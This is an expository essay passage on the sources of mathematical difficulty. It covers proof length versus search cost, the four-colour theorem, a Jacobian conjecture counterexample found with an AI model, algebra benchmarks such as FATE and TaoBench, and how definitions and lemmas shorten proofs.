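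Token counts are harder to interpret. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on harder questions, but that shorter attempts at the same question did better. On several AIME problems in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fell. These results alone don't show that thinking for too long causes a model's errors.

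*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It also found that accuracy falls after about 2,000 tokens among chains of reasoning that are still unfinished. But the chains that kept going from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens became more accurate over that span, by 8.5 percentage points in one small model and 20 points in a larger one. The average fell because the chains that finished early, and so dropped out of the group, were more often right. A long chain is therefore better evidence that a problem is hard for the model than that length caused the failure.

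Models may also write long proofs because they are stuck. The longest proof in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had 2,045 lines and was wrong, although for several strong models the correct proofs were longer than average.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map of connected countries so that countries sharing a stretch of border get different colours. As *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) explains, every proof so far follows a strategy outlined by Heesch. The prover lists a set of configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries, and shows that every map must contain at least one of them and that none can occur in a smallest counterexample. A smallest counterexample would then have to contain a configuration that it cannot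 contain, so no counterexample exists.

Appel and Haken completed the first such proof in 1976 with the help of a computer. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) puts their list at about 2,000 configurations, which they later reduced to 1,476. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas used 633. In *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues explain that they wrote out their argument except for two lemmas, which they left to a computer. The 2009 proof used 2,822 configurations because it allowed only the most basic kind. It is longer than the others but technically simpler.

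The number of cases was a serious obstacle for people working by hand because, as in the reliability model, thousands of checks leave plenty of room for mistakes. But the checks on different configurations do not depend on one another, so this part of the proof is long without being deep. A computer can work through it routinely, but the computer did not supply the reduction from infinitely many maps to a finite list.

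Mathematicians still divide the work between human reasoning and computer checking. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) proves a stronger result that also gives a faster way to colour maps. The hardest part of the proof involves far too many possible arrangements for a computer to check, so the authors first had to reduce the number by reasoning. The length of a proof therefore doesn't make a problem hard if someone has found a strategy that makes the steps routine and a machine can carry them out.

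### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn n complex numbers into n others. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches volume near each point, and the map is locally reversible wherever the determinant is not zero. The conjecture, which grew out of a question Keller asked in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

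On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof dated the same day.

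This proof is about as short and shallow as a proof of a famous result could be, but people had looked for an answer for 87 years. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes a forum user who said in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a bright undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample.

Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, why brute force was unlikely to find the counterexample. For a map of this degree, the Jacobian determinant could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip), all of which must vanish. A general map has only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 in each of its three coordinates.

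The cancellation is less mysterious when viewed in terms of polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways. If the two factors have no root in common, it stays clear which root belongs to which factor when the cubic changes slightly. Multiplication is then reversible locally but not globally. Tao shows that the counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map, written in different coordinates.

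*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives an even more elementary route. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and, after seeing Alpöge's map, tried to find a counterexample by always making the simplest and most likely choice. He fixed the third coordinate as x + x²y + x³z, assumed that the other two were linear in z, and continued in this way through roughly eight choices. Between choices, he needed little more than differentiation and comparing coefficients. He got essentially the same map as Alpöge.

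Eight choices with three options each would give only 6,561 routes, few enough for a patient person to try, but that count depends on hindsight. Van den Essen modelled his third coordinate on Alpöge's, and writes that extending the simpler polynomial x + x²y to three dimensions had at first seemed too much to hope for. Before July 2026, a mathematician also had to decide whether to look for a counterexample at all, and in how many dimensions. Two dimensions would have been a poor place to look. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that Moh had already ruled out counterexamples there up to degree 100, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

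It is unclear how much searching Alpöge and the AI model did, though Bartosz Naskręcki cautions in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that the result took more than a one-line prompt. However much they did, a problem can be hard without having a long proof. The problems in First Proof, whose human proofs had to fit within a few pages, also suggest this.

### Does search cost explain difficulty?

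The best defence of the first account is that research problems are hard because their proofs take more work to find, whatever their written length. This explanation fits both the four-colour theorem, which became manageable once a strategy made its many cases routine, and the Jacobian counterexample, which was short but had to be found among a vast number of alternatives.

Explaining a problem's difficulty by its search cost is nearly circular, because search cost is the work needed to find a proof. To explain anything, the account must predict search cost from things that someone can estimate beforehand, such as the number of choices, how often the solver gets similar choices right, and how soon dead ends become visible.

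An accurate count of the attempts a solver needs may not show what makes a problem hard. If a problem requires 60 ordinary choices and a solver gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, the solver needs about 650,000 attempts on average. Another problem requires 19 such choices and one unusual one, where the solver tries the right move only once in 10,000 times. This problem takes about 690,000 attempts on average, so by this measure the two look about equally hard.

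The two problems respond differently to training. If practice on easier problems raises the solver's success on ordinary choices to 90 per cent, the problem with 60 ordinary choices needs only about 560 attempts. The one with the unusual move still needs about 74,000, and if the solver never considers that move, no number of attempts will be enough. Only the problem with 60 ordinary choices is hard in the way the first account describes.

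Hints can help distinguish difficulty that comes from many ordinary choices from difficulty that comes from one unusual move. Revealing one ordinary choice saves a fifth of the attempts, while revealing the unusual move cuts them from 690,000 to about 70. Pharos took roughly 40 per cent less time with hints, which suggests that they did not supply a move it would almost never have tried. But this is one pair of runs on one problem, and elapsed time is only a rough substitute for the number of attempts.

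## Difficulty as need for new definitions and ideas

A solver may never consider the right move because it depends on a concept that nobody has defined yet. On this account, research is harder than competition mathematics because mathematicians cannot feasibly solve some research problems with existing concepts. Anyone can remove a new definition from a proof by replacing the defined term with the words that define it, but the claim is that nobody would find the resulting proof without first having the definition.

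### Five demands on the solver

When people say that a problem needs new ideas, they may mean any of five demands.

| Demand | Example | Knowledge or novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Use a given definition never met before | "Fragrant" sets at the 2016 IMO | Knowledge |
| Recall a specialised definition or result | The theory of Gorenstein rings, a topic in graduate algebra | Knowledge |
| Join known ideas from distant fields | Furstenberg's proof of Szemerédi's theorem | Novelty |
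| Introduce a new definition | Kummer's ideal numbers | Novelty |
| Build a theory | The theory that grew out of Galois's groups | Novelty |

A 2016 IMO problem called a set of positive integers fragrant if it has at least two members and each shares a prime factor with another member. The term was new to contestants. The setters had already invented the definition, but a solver still has to learn how the concept behaves. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative, including as a slope, as a speed and through the formal definition. A solver given only a formal definition must work out the other ways of thinking alone.

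Szemerédi proved in 1975, with a combinatorial argument, that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers also contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Two years later Furstenberg connected the theorem to a distant field by proving it with ergodic theory, which studies how often a moving system returns close to an earlier state. The AI-generated result about distances between points in the plane may be a recent example of such a connection. Szemerédi's theorem did not need ergodic theory, since he had already proved it without it. A problem needs a new idea only if every feasible solution uses it, which can't be established from a single solution.

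A new definition may serve a single proof, while building a theory means developing a system of definitions and theorems that answers many questions, including some that nobody had asked before.

### Galois and equations solvable by radicals

An equation is solvable by radicals if a formula gives its roots in terms of its coefficients, using only arithmetic and square roots, cube roots and so on. The quadratic formula does this for degree two, and Italian mathematicians found formulas for degrees three and four in the sixteenth century. In 1824 Abel proved that no such formula covers all equations of degree five. Some of them, such as x⁵ = 2, are still solvable by radicals, and Abel's theorem did not determine which ones.

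Galois answered this in a memoir he submitted in 1831, which Liouville published in 1846, after Galois's death. He looked at the ways of rearranging an equation's roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients. For example, (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange four roots, but any that moves √2 to √3 breaks the relation that the square of √2 is 2. Only four rearrangements preserve every relation: swapping √2 with −√2, swapping √3 with −√3, doing both, and moving nothing. These four form the group of the equation.

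Extracting a root can shrink this group. If √2 counts as known, it has to stay in place, and only two rearrangements remain. If √3 is known as well, only one remains. Galois found that if p is prime and the pth roots of 1 are already known, adding a pth root of a known number either leaves the group unchanged or cuts it to a normal subgroup 1/p as large. A subgroup is normal if performing a rearrangement from the larger group, then one from the subgroup, then undoing the first always gives a member of the subgroup. An equation is solvable by radicals exactly when a series of such cuts can reduce its group to the one rearrangement that moves nothing.

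The group of x⁵ = 2 has 20 members, and the chain runs through groups of size 10 and 5 down to 1. The group of x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 contains all 120 rearrangements of the five roots. It has a normal subgroup of size 60, but that subgroup's only normal subgroups are itself and the group of size 1. The chain therefore stops at size 60, so no formula of this kind gives the roots.

Abel had settled the question of a general formula without using the group of an equation or the concept of a normal subgroup. Those ideas seem to have been needed to determine which individual equations are solvable. Later mathematicians spent decades turning Galois's definitions into the theory taught today, so the case involves both new definitions and the building of a theory.

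### Kummer's ideal numbers

A whole number splits into primes in only one way. The number 60 is both 4 × 15 and 6 × 10, but splitting the factors further gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 either way. In 1847 Lamé presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the Paris Academy that assumed the same was true in certain larger number systems. Liouville questioned this assumption, and Kummer wrote to him that he had disproved it three years earlier.

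Kummer's own examples are complicated, but numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole numbers, show the same failure. In this system

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

and none of the four factors splits further. Kummer's idea was to treat the system as if it had missing factors. Suppose there were P, Q and R such that 2 = P × P, 3 = Q × R, 1 + √−5 = P × Q and 1 − √−5 = P × R. Both factorisations of 6 would then break down into P × P × Q × R, and factorisation would be unique again.

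No numbers in the system can be P, Q and R, but Kummer could define divisibility by them. A number a + b√−5 counts as divisible by P if a + b is even, by Q if a − b is a multiple of 3, and by R if a + b is a multiple of 3. For 1 + √−5, a + b is 2 and a − b is 0, so it is divisible by P and Q but not by R, as it should be. Kummer called such factors ideal numbers. He used them to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for a large class of exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

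In 1871 Dedekind replaced ideal numbers with ideals, which are sets of actual numbers. The ideal number P becomes the set of all a + b√−5 for which a + b is even. Students now learn about ideals in a first course on abstract algebra, and Mathlib contains the definition. A solver today can use a concept that Kummer had to invent, so whether a problem requires a new definition depends on which definitions are already available.

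In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* (2008), the philosopher Jamie Tappenden uses the word "prime" to argue that one definition can be mathematically better than another, not just more convenient. At school, a prime is a number greater than 1 that doesn't split into smaller factors. It can also be defined as a number greater than 1 that divides a product only if it divides at least one of the factors. For the positive whole numbers, the two definitions give the same primes. They differ among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, because 2 doesn't split there but divides (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), which is 6, without dividing either factor. Algebraists now use the second definition because it leads to better theorems in other number systems. Someone who knew only the whole numbers would have little reason to prefer it.

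### An auxiliary construction at the olympiad

Contest problems can require ideas too. Problem 5 at the 1995 IMO concerns a convex hexagon ABCDEF in which AB = BC = CD and DE = EF = FA, with angles of 60° at C and F. Points G and H lie inside the hexagon, and angles AGB and DHE are both 120°. Contestants must prove that AG + GB + GH + DH + HE is at least as long as CF.

The five lengths don't form a path, so it is hard to compare them with a single line. The solution adds two points that aren't in the problem. Triangle BCD is equilateral, so BD = AB, and for the same reason AE = DE. This makes A and D mirror images in the line BE. Reflecting C and F in that line gives the new points C′ and F′, with C′F′ = CF.

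The triangles ABC′ and DEF′ are equilateral and lie outside the hexagon. Since angle AGB is 120° and angle AC′B is 60°, A, G, B and C′ lie on a circle, and Ptolemy's theorem gives AG + GB = GC′. In the same way, DH + HE = HF′. The five lengths add up to the length of the path from C′ through G and H to F′, which can't be shorter than the straight line C′F′.

This solution needs no new definition, since reflections and equilateral triangles are on the syllabus. The hard part is thinking of the two points. A contestant who has already seen an equilateral triangle built opposite a 120° angle will find the idea much sooner, so even here, whether an idea is new may depend on the solver.

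*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of difficulty as a burden of discovery, separate from tedious calculation. The researchers had AI agents rewrite 100 problems, including contest problems, to make the key insight harder to find, and rejected rewrites that only added computation. On the versions written by Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner's success rate fell from 48 to 8 per cent, while that of GPT-5.2 at its high setting fell only from 70 to 61 per cent. These figures are rough, because AI models wrote, checked and graded the problems, but they suggest that setters can demand more insight without going beyond the syllabus. The need for ideas therefore doesn't distinguish research from contests, though the need for new definitions still might.

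### FATE, a ladder within algebra

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) has three levels of problems in abstract and commutative algebra, all stated in Lean. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate examinations, and FATE-X has 100 at or above the level of doctoral qualifying examinations. Nearly twenty algebraists collected 400 candidates for the two upper levels from textbooks, examinations and research papers. Five Lean specialists formalised half of them, and two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours on corrections.

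To test the order of difficulty, Jiang and colleagues gave doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra five problems each, in ordinary language, and two and a half hours to solve them. The participants solved 73 per cent of the FATE-H problems and 21 per cent of the FATE-X problems. They had only about half an hour per problem, so the low score on FATE-X may reflect a lack of time as well as of ideas or knowledge.

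In FATE-X, 38 per cent of the problems need definitions absent from Mathlib, 2.4 each on average. The formalisers wrote these definitions out above each problem, so the solver does not have to invent them. Most algebraists would also recognise many of them, such as that of a Gorenstein ring. The solver must, however, work without the lemmas that Mathlib supplies for concepts it already defines. Jiang and colleagues found that AI models rarely proved such lemmas for themselves.

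They also compare three problems, one from each level, in which the solver must show that a group is not simple. A simple group, such as the group of 60 rearrangements above, has no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial one. All three solutions use Sylow's theorem, which restricts how many subgroups of certain sizes a group can have. The FATE-M problem needs the theorem for one prime, and the FATE-H problem needs it for several primes, followed by a count of elements. In the FATE-X problem, these steps still leave some possibilities, so the solver must also examine a subgroup called a normaliser and apply the theorem again.

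Jiang and colleagues describe this last step as extracting a new mathematical object. The object is new to the argument, but standard textbooks define normalisers, so the step is closer to adding C′ and F′ to the hexagon than to inventing ideal numbers.

AI results on FATE have improved quickly. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports results for a ByteDance system. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested a simple harness around Claude Opus 4.5 in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. The most recent figures in the table come from Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) and are the company's own claim.

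| Source of the result | Problems solved on FATE-H | Problems solved on FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, best of eight models, 64 attempts per problem | 3 | 0 |
| *Seed-Prover 1.5*, December 2025 | 80 | 33 |
| Requena and colleagues, February 2026, one run per problem | 66 | 24 |
| Mistral AI, July 2026 | 87 | 34 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the systems had very different budgets. More importantly, much of the rise may come from better use of Lean. In the first tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved no FATE-X problem in Lean, yet human experts judged 33 per cent of its ordinary-language arguments correct on a single attempt. This rose to 43 per cent when the model was asked for the mathematics alone. Of its 71 correct arguments on FATE-H, 70 failed in Lean, and the errors included invented or misused Mathlib results. The best Lean score on FATE-X in the table is about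 the same as the score this older model had already achieved in ordinary language.

Knowledge plays a part on FATE-H, where *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports about ten searches of Mathlib per attempt, compared with one or two on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. But missing definitions can't explain all the failures on FATE-X. They affect 38 of its 100 problems, so a system that solves 34 must fail on at least 28 of the other 62.

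### What an unfamiliar definition costs

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much performance drops when a problem supplies its own definitions. It took 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many standard concepts from scratch, and stated each one in two equivalent ways, with Tao's definitions and with Mathlib's. Specialised provers' success rates were about 26 percentage points lower with Tao's definitions. The best of these provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 109 problems with Mathlib's definitions and 74 with Tao's. The drop was smaller for general-purpose models. GPT-5.1, for instance, solved 97 with Mathlib's definitions and 78 with Tao's.

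Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalise poorly to unfamiliar definitions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two versions also differ in which proved results the solver can cite. Mathlib has many results about its own definitions, while a solver working with Tao's definitions may have to prove some of them again. The proof using Tao's definitions can therefore be longer even for someone who understands both sets of definitions perfectly. A fairer comparison would supply the same lemmas in both versions.

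These results concern definitions that someone else wrote, as does lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, whose problems are meant to be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. A high score on such a collection is evidence that a system can use concepts, but not that it can invent them.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an established way of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before. OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems for AI models, adapts these categories.

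Boden's categories fit some of the cases well. Furstenberg's use of ergodic theory looks combinational, and Kummer's ideal numbers look transformational. But the classification depends on what the conceptual space includes. Kummer transformed the space if it contains only the concepts that number theorists used in 1840, but he explored it if it contains every definition that someone could write in Lean, because Lean's rules already allow his definition. Geraint Wiggins, who gave Boden's account a mathematical form in 2006, describes transformation as exploration among possible spaces.

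It is even harder to tell which kind of creativity an unsolved problem will need. The prime number theorem describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, and every proof known in 1921 used functions of complex numbers. G. H. Hardy said that year that a proof without them seemed extraordinarily unlikely, but Selberg and Erdős found one in 1948. The Jacobian conjecture also seemed to need new theory, until a counterexample with a short formula refuted it in three dimensions. Experts can also underestimate the need for new theory. Lamé thought known methods could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Wiles's proof in the 1990s relied on theories that didn't exist in Lamé's time.

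Philosophers have not found a feature of theorems that would help grade open problems. In 2015, *Philosophia Mathematica* published a special issue on mathematical depth, meaning the quality mathematicians praise when they call a theorem deep, not the longest chain of dependent results. In *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem*, Andrew Arana observes that there is no agreed account of this quality and considers four possible accounts. If depth lies in what a proof needs or what a theorem leads to, it is little help with open problems, since nobody has seen the proof or the consequences.

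### Whether every new idea is a recombination

A sceptic can argue that new ideas are always old ones rearranged. Lagrange had studied permutations of roots sixty years before Galois. Kummer could already draw on ordinary divisibility and prime factorization. After seeing the Jacobian counterexample, van den Essen rebuilt it from simple choices. The sceptic's claim is literally true in Lean, where every definition is an expression built from earlier terms.

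This objection is weaker than it seems, because someone who knows the answer can pick out its ingredients and ignore the enormous number of other combinations that people could have tried. To test for novelty, testers have to fix the library before anyone attempts the problem. A concept then counts as new if it is not in the library, even if its parts are ordinary. For an AI system, the library should include its training data as well as Mathlib. This rules out the historical cases for any system trained on modern text, which already covers groups and ideals.

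A definition's absence from the library is too weak a test by itself, because a solver who names an arbitrary set has also introduced a new definition. Testers could check whether the definition matters by giving it to some solvers as a hint. If those solvers succeed and hardly anyone else does, the missing concept was a large part of the difficulty. But someone must already have found the definition, so testers can't use this comparison to grade an open problem.

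It also can't show whether a definition is worth keeping. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that choosing which concepts deserve definitions is half of mathematics. He wrote in August 2026 that no AI system yet did this, although he knew of nothing that prevents one from proposing its own definitions. He doubts that training a system to rank definitions would be enough, because a concept's value depends on whether mathematicians can build on it, which nobody knows at the time of the ranking. Dedekind's ideals, for example, built on Kummer's ideal numbers but came more than two decades later.

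## How definitions shorten proofs

Anyone can replace a new term with its definition, so proof length and new definitions are not independent causes of difficulty. A solver can sometimes avoid inventing a concept by writing a longer proof, and logicians have worked out how much longer the proof may have to be.

### Why a definition proves nothing new

An explicit definition introduces a term and fixes its meaning using terms already in the library. For example, a whole number is square-free if no square greater than 1 divides it. Adding such a definition is conservative, which means that any statement that doesn't contain the new term and can be proved with the definition can also be proved without the definition. Replacing "n is square-free" with "no square greater than 1 divides n" on every line of the first proof gives the second. The definition becomes the trivial claim that no such square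 divides n exactly when no such square divides n, and all the other steps remain valid.

A definition can also name an object, such as the smallest prime factor of 60, but someone must first prove that exactly one such object exists. There is no largest prime, so anyone who defined c as "the largest prime" and then used it would be assuming something false.

### What unfolding costs

Unfolding a term means replacing it with its definition, which usually adds only a few words. But the added length multiplies when definitions build on one another. Let t₁ = x × x, t₂ = t₁ × t₁, t₃ = t₂ × t₂, and so on. Each term contains twice as many copies of x as the one before, so tₙ contains 2ⁿ of them. Fully unfolding t₁₀ gives 1,024 copies of x, and t₄₀ gives about 1.1 trillion.

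Something similar happens in the textbooks of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name. In *The ineffable name of 1*, Mathias (1999) calculated that their original definition of the number 1 unfolds to 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, enough to fill over a million books. The 1970 edition defined ordered pairs instead of taking them as basic, which raised the count to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴. Yet Mathias also gives a definition of 1 in Bourbaki's system that unfolds to only 176 symbols. A huge unfolded length may therefore come from roundabout definitions rather than a complicated concept.

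Unfolding also makes statements longer than they need to be, even without definitions. A statement about t₄₀ can instead begin "for any numbers y₁ to y₄₀, if y₁ = x × x, y₂ = y₁ × y₁ and so on", and then use y₄₀ in place of t₄₀. This adds forty short conditions instead of a trillion symbols. Similarly, "both a and b are square-free" is equivalent to "every number equal to a or b is square-free", which mentions the property only once, so nested definitions need not double the length at each level.

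Avigad (2001) proved in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic* that removing the definitions from a proof increases its length at most polynomially in any classical first-order theory that proves that at least two objects exist. First-order logic allows statements about all objects but not about all properties of objects. A polynomial increase can still be large. If it were cubic, 1,000 lines would become a billion. But this is far less than repeated doubling would produce, so the largest savings must come from something other than naming.

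### Lemmas and the cost of removing them

Suppose that 0 has some property P, and that whenever a number m has P, so does m + 1. We want to prove that 2⁴⁰ has P without assuming the principle of induction. Proving this one number at a time takes about 1.1 trillion steps.

A shorter proof defines a jump of m as safe if x + m has P for every number x that has P. A jump of 1 is safe by assumption. If a jump of m is safe, so is a jump of 2m, because it is two jumps of m. Doubling forty times shows that a jump of 2⁴⁰ is safe, and since 0 has P, so does 2⁴⁰.

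This proof is a chain of forty lemmas, each of which uses the previous one twice. Replacing the word "safe" with its one-line definition would lengthen the proof only slightly, but removing the lemmas would mean repeating the earlier proof at each use, which brings back the trillion steps. The definition matters mainly because it makes the doubling lemma easy to state and to think of.

Proof theorists call the use of a lemma a cut. One derivation establishes A, another derives C from A, and the cut joins them into a proof of C. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that every theorem of first-order logic can be proved without cuts. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains the argument, which replaces a cut on a compound lemma with cuts on its parts. If the lemma has the form "if B, then D", the new proof first establishes B, uses it to derive D, and then derives C from D. The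 parts are simpler than the lemma, so the process eventually ends, but it may copy the lemma's proof once for every use.

Removing cuts makes the proof longer, but leaves only parts of the theorem and its assumptions, with particular values filled in. The proof therefore contains no concept from outside the problem. In the example, safe jumps disappear and only the long sequence of steps from 0 to 2⁴⁰ remains.

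Lemmas save many more steps when they are about other lemmas. Call a number m strong if, whenever a jump of j is safe, a jump of 2ᵐ × j is safe too. The doubling lemma shows that 1 is strong. If m is strong, then so is 2m, because applying the rule for m twice multiplies the jump by 2²ᵐ. Five doublings show that 32 is strong, so a jump of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, is safe. Five doublings in the original argument reached a jump of only 32. A third layer, built on strong numbers in the same way, reaches 2^(2³²), which has about 1.3 billion digits. Each layer adds a few lines to the proof and increases the number of steps saved by another exponential.

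Around 1980, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved that no method of removing cuts can avoid this kind of growth. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* presents a version of Orevkov's theorem that uses a statement for each number k. These statements have proofs with lemmas that grow only in proportion to k, but their shortest cut-free proofs grow like a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height increases with k.

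*Don't eliminate cut*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher George Boolos, gives an example of how much lemmas can shorten a proof. According to Aryal's summary, the derivation fits on a few pages with a handful of lemmas, but without them (a "cut-free" derivation) it would not fit in the physical universe.

### Stronger logic and stronger axioms

Boolos's later paper *A Curious Inference* (1987) concerns a problem that first-order lemmas cannot make manageable. Its assumptions resemble those about P: the number 1 has a property D, and if a number has D, so does the next. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has D, where f is an extremely fast-growing function. Its first row, f(1, x), is 2x, its second is 2ˣ, and its third is a tower of x twos. Each later row repeats the operation of the row before. The value of f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

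*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) puts the shortest cut-free first-order proof at around f(5, 5) steps. Layers of lemmas like those about safe jumps and strong numbers would not shorten it enough, because each layer removes one exponential and the number of exponentials is astronomical.

Boolos's short proof uses second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties. It relies on the comprehension principle, under which every condition expressible in the language defines a property. Call a number reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. Induction holds for reachable numbers by definition, and a short argument shows that applying f to reachable numbers gives a reachable number. So f(5, 5) is reachable, and since 1 has D and D passes from each number to the next, f(5, 5) has D. *Who Finds the Short Proof?*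 (2022) explains that the idea is to choose instances of comprehension that make helpful lemmas available.

Stronger axioms can shorten proofs even more. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that no computable function limits how much moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs. One example is the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a shorter proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it existed, which would contradict the statement. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every shorter string of symbols, but that proof has at least a googolplex symbols. A system that can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic can turn this argument into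 a short proof.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, cite a related theorem of Pavel Pudlák. It concerns the claim that a sufficiently rich, consistent system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Any proof of this claim within the system has a length at least proportional to √k, whatever definitions its author introduces. Adding an axiom that the system is consistent makes the claim almost immediate.

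| What a solver adds | Can it prove new theorems in the old vocabulary? | How much longer proofs can get without it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit definition | No | Polynomially, in most first-order theories |
| A lemma | No | Faster than any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Stronger axioms | Yes | By more than any computable function of the short proof's length |

Most research problems stay within fixed axioms, and Lean's logic already allows statements about all properties. Definitions and lemmas therefore matter most for the difficulty ladder.

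### Longer or newer?

Whether a problem is hard because it is long or because a concept is missing depends on the library. If the library contains safe jumps and the doubling lemma, proving that 2⁴⁰ has P is routine and takes about forty lines. Without them, a solver who uses only the given terms needs a trillion steps, while one who thinks of safe jumps can again write a short proof. The first solver would say that the problem was long, the second would say that it needed a new definition, and both would be right.

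The solver's computing speed matters too. A computer that handled a billion steps per second would finish the trillion-step proof in about 18 minutes without needing a new concept. No computer could do this for 2^(2³²), so in that case the concept is indispensable in practice.

For example, the Lean version of the AI-generated proof about distances in the plane was so long mainly because Mathlib lacked one theorem. Once Mathlib includes that theorem, a proof that relies on it will be much shorter, although the mathematics will be the same. It is hard to say what an AI system's library contains, because nobody has a full list of the definitions and results the system has learned.

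Some problems need long proofs under any library that does not already contain their answers. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of proving that a large logical formula, built from "and", "or" and "not", is false for every choice of truth values. Researchers believe that for typical formulas of this kind, the shortest proofs are exponentially long and no system of definitions would help. So the account of difficulty based on proof length overlaps with the one based on new definitions, but they are not the same.

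### Measurements in Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues, including the mathematician Michael Freedman, measured how much ordinary mathematics depends on definitions, something worst-case theorems do not show. They used an October 2025 version of Mathlib with about 464,000 entries. For each definition or theorem, they counted the tokens in its source text (its wrapped length) and the basic symbols left after expanding every reference (its unwrapped length). They also recorded its depth, the length of the longest chain of references below it.

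The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, as it does for t₁, t₂ and t₃. The entries' median source text, however, stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at every depth up to about 300 levels, apart from some outliers. The largest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

The result may need fewer than 10¹⁰⁴ symbols without definitions, because that count unfolds definitions in the wasteful way and repeats a lemma's proof at every use. The count can also be huge for trivial entries, such as a seven-token abbreviation that unwraps to 10⁴⁸ symbols. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, found that a variant of unwrapped length differs as much among Mathlib's own areas as among separate libraries. The measure is therefore a poor basis for comparing how well different authors use definitions.

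Within single proofs, the savings are usually small. Aryal compared about 143,000 Mathlib proofs with their own cut-free forms, treating each intermediate claim inside a proof as a cut. About 74 per cent of these claims occur only once after their introduction, so naming them saves nothing. Even storing every repeated part just once would halve the length of only about 2 per cent of the proofs. In rare cases, the cut-free form is at least 2³⁰⁰ times as long as the original. Writing out the proof of each local lemma wherever another proof cites it roughly doubles the length of the median Mathlib project.

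These modest factors are compatible with the enormous totals, because doubling at each of 300 levels multiplies the length by about 10⁹⁰. Aryal's method also misses the important savings that come from general lemmas. It detects a repeated part only when the copies are identical, but a general lemma, like the one about safe jumps, applies to different numbers each time.

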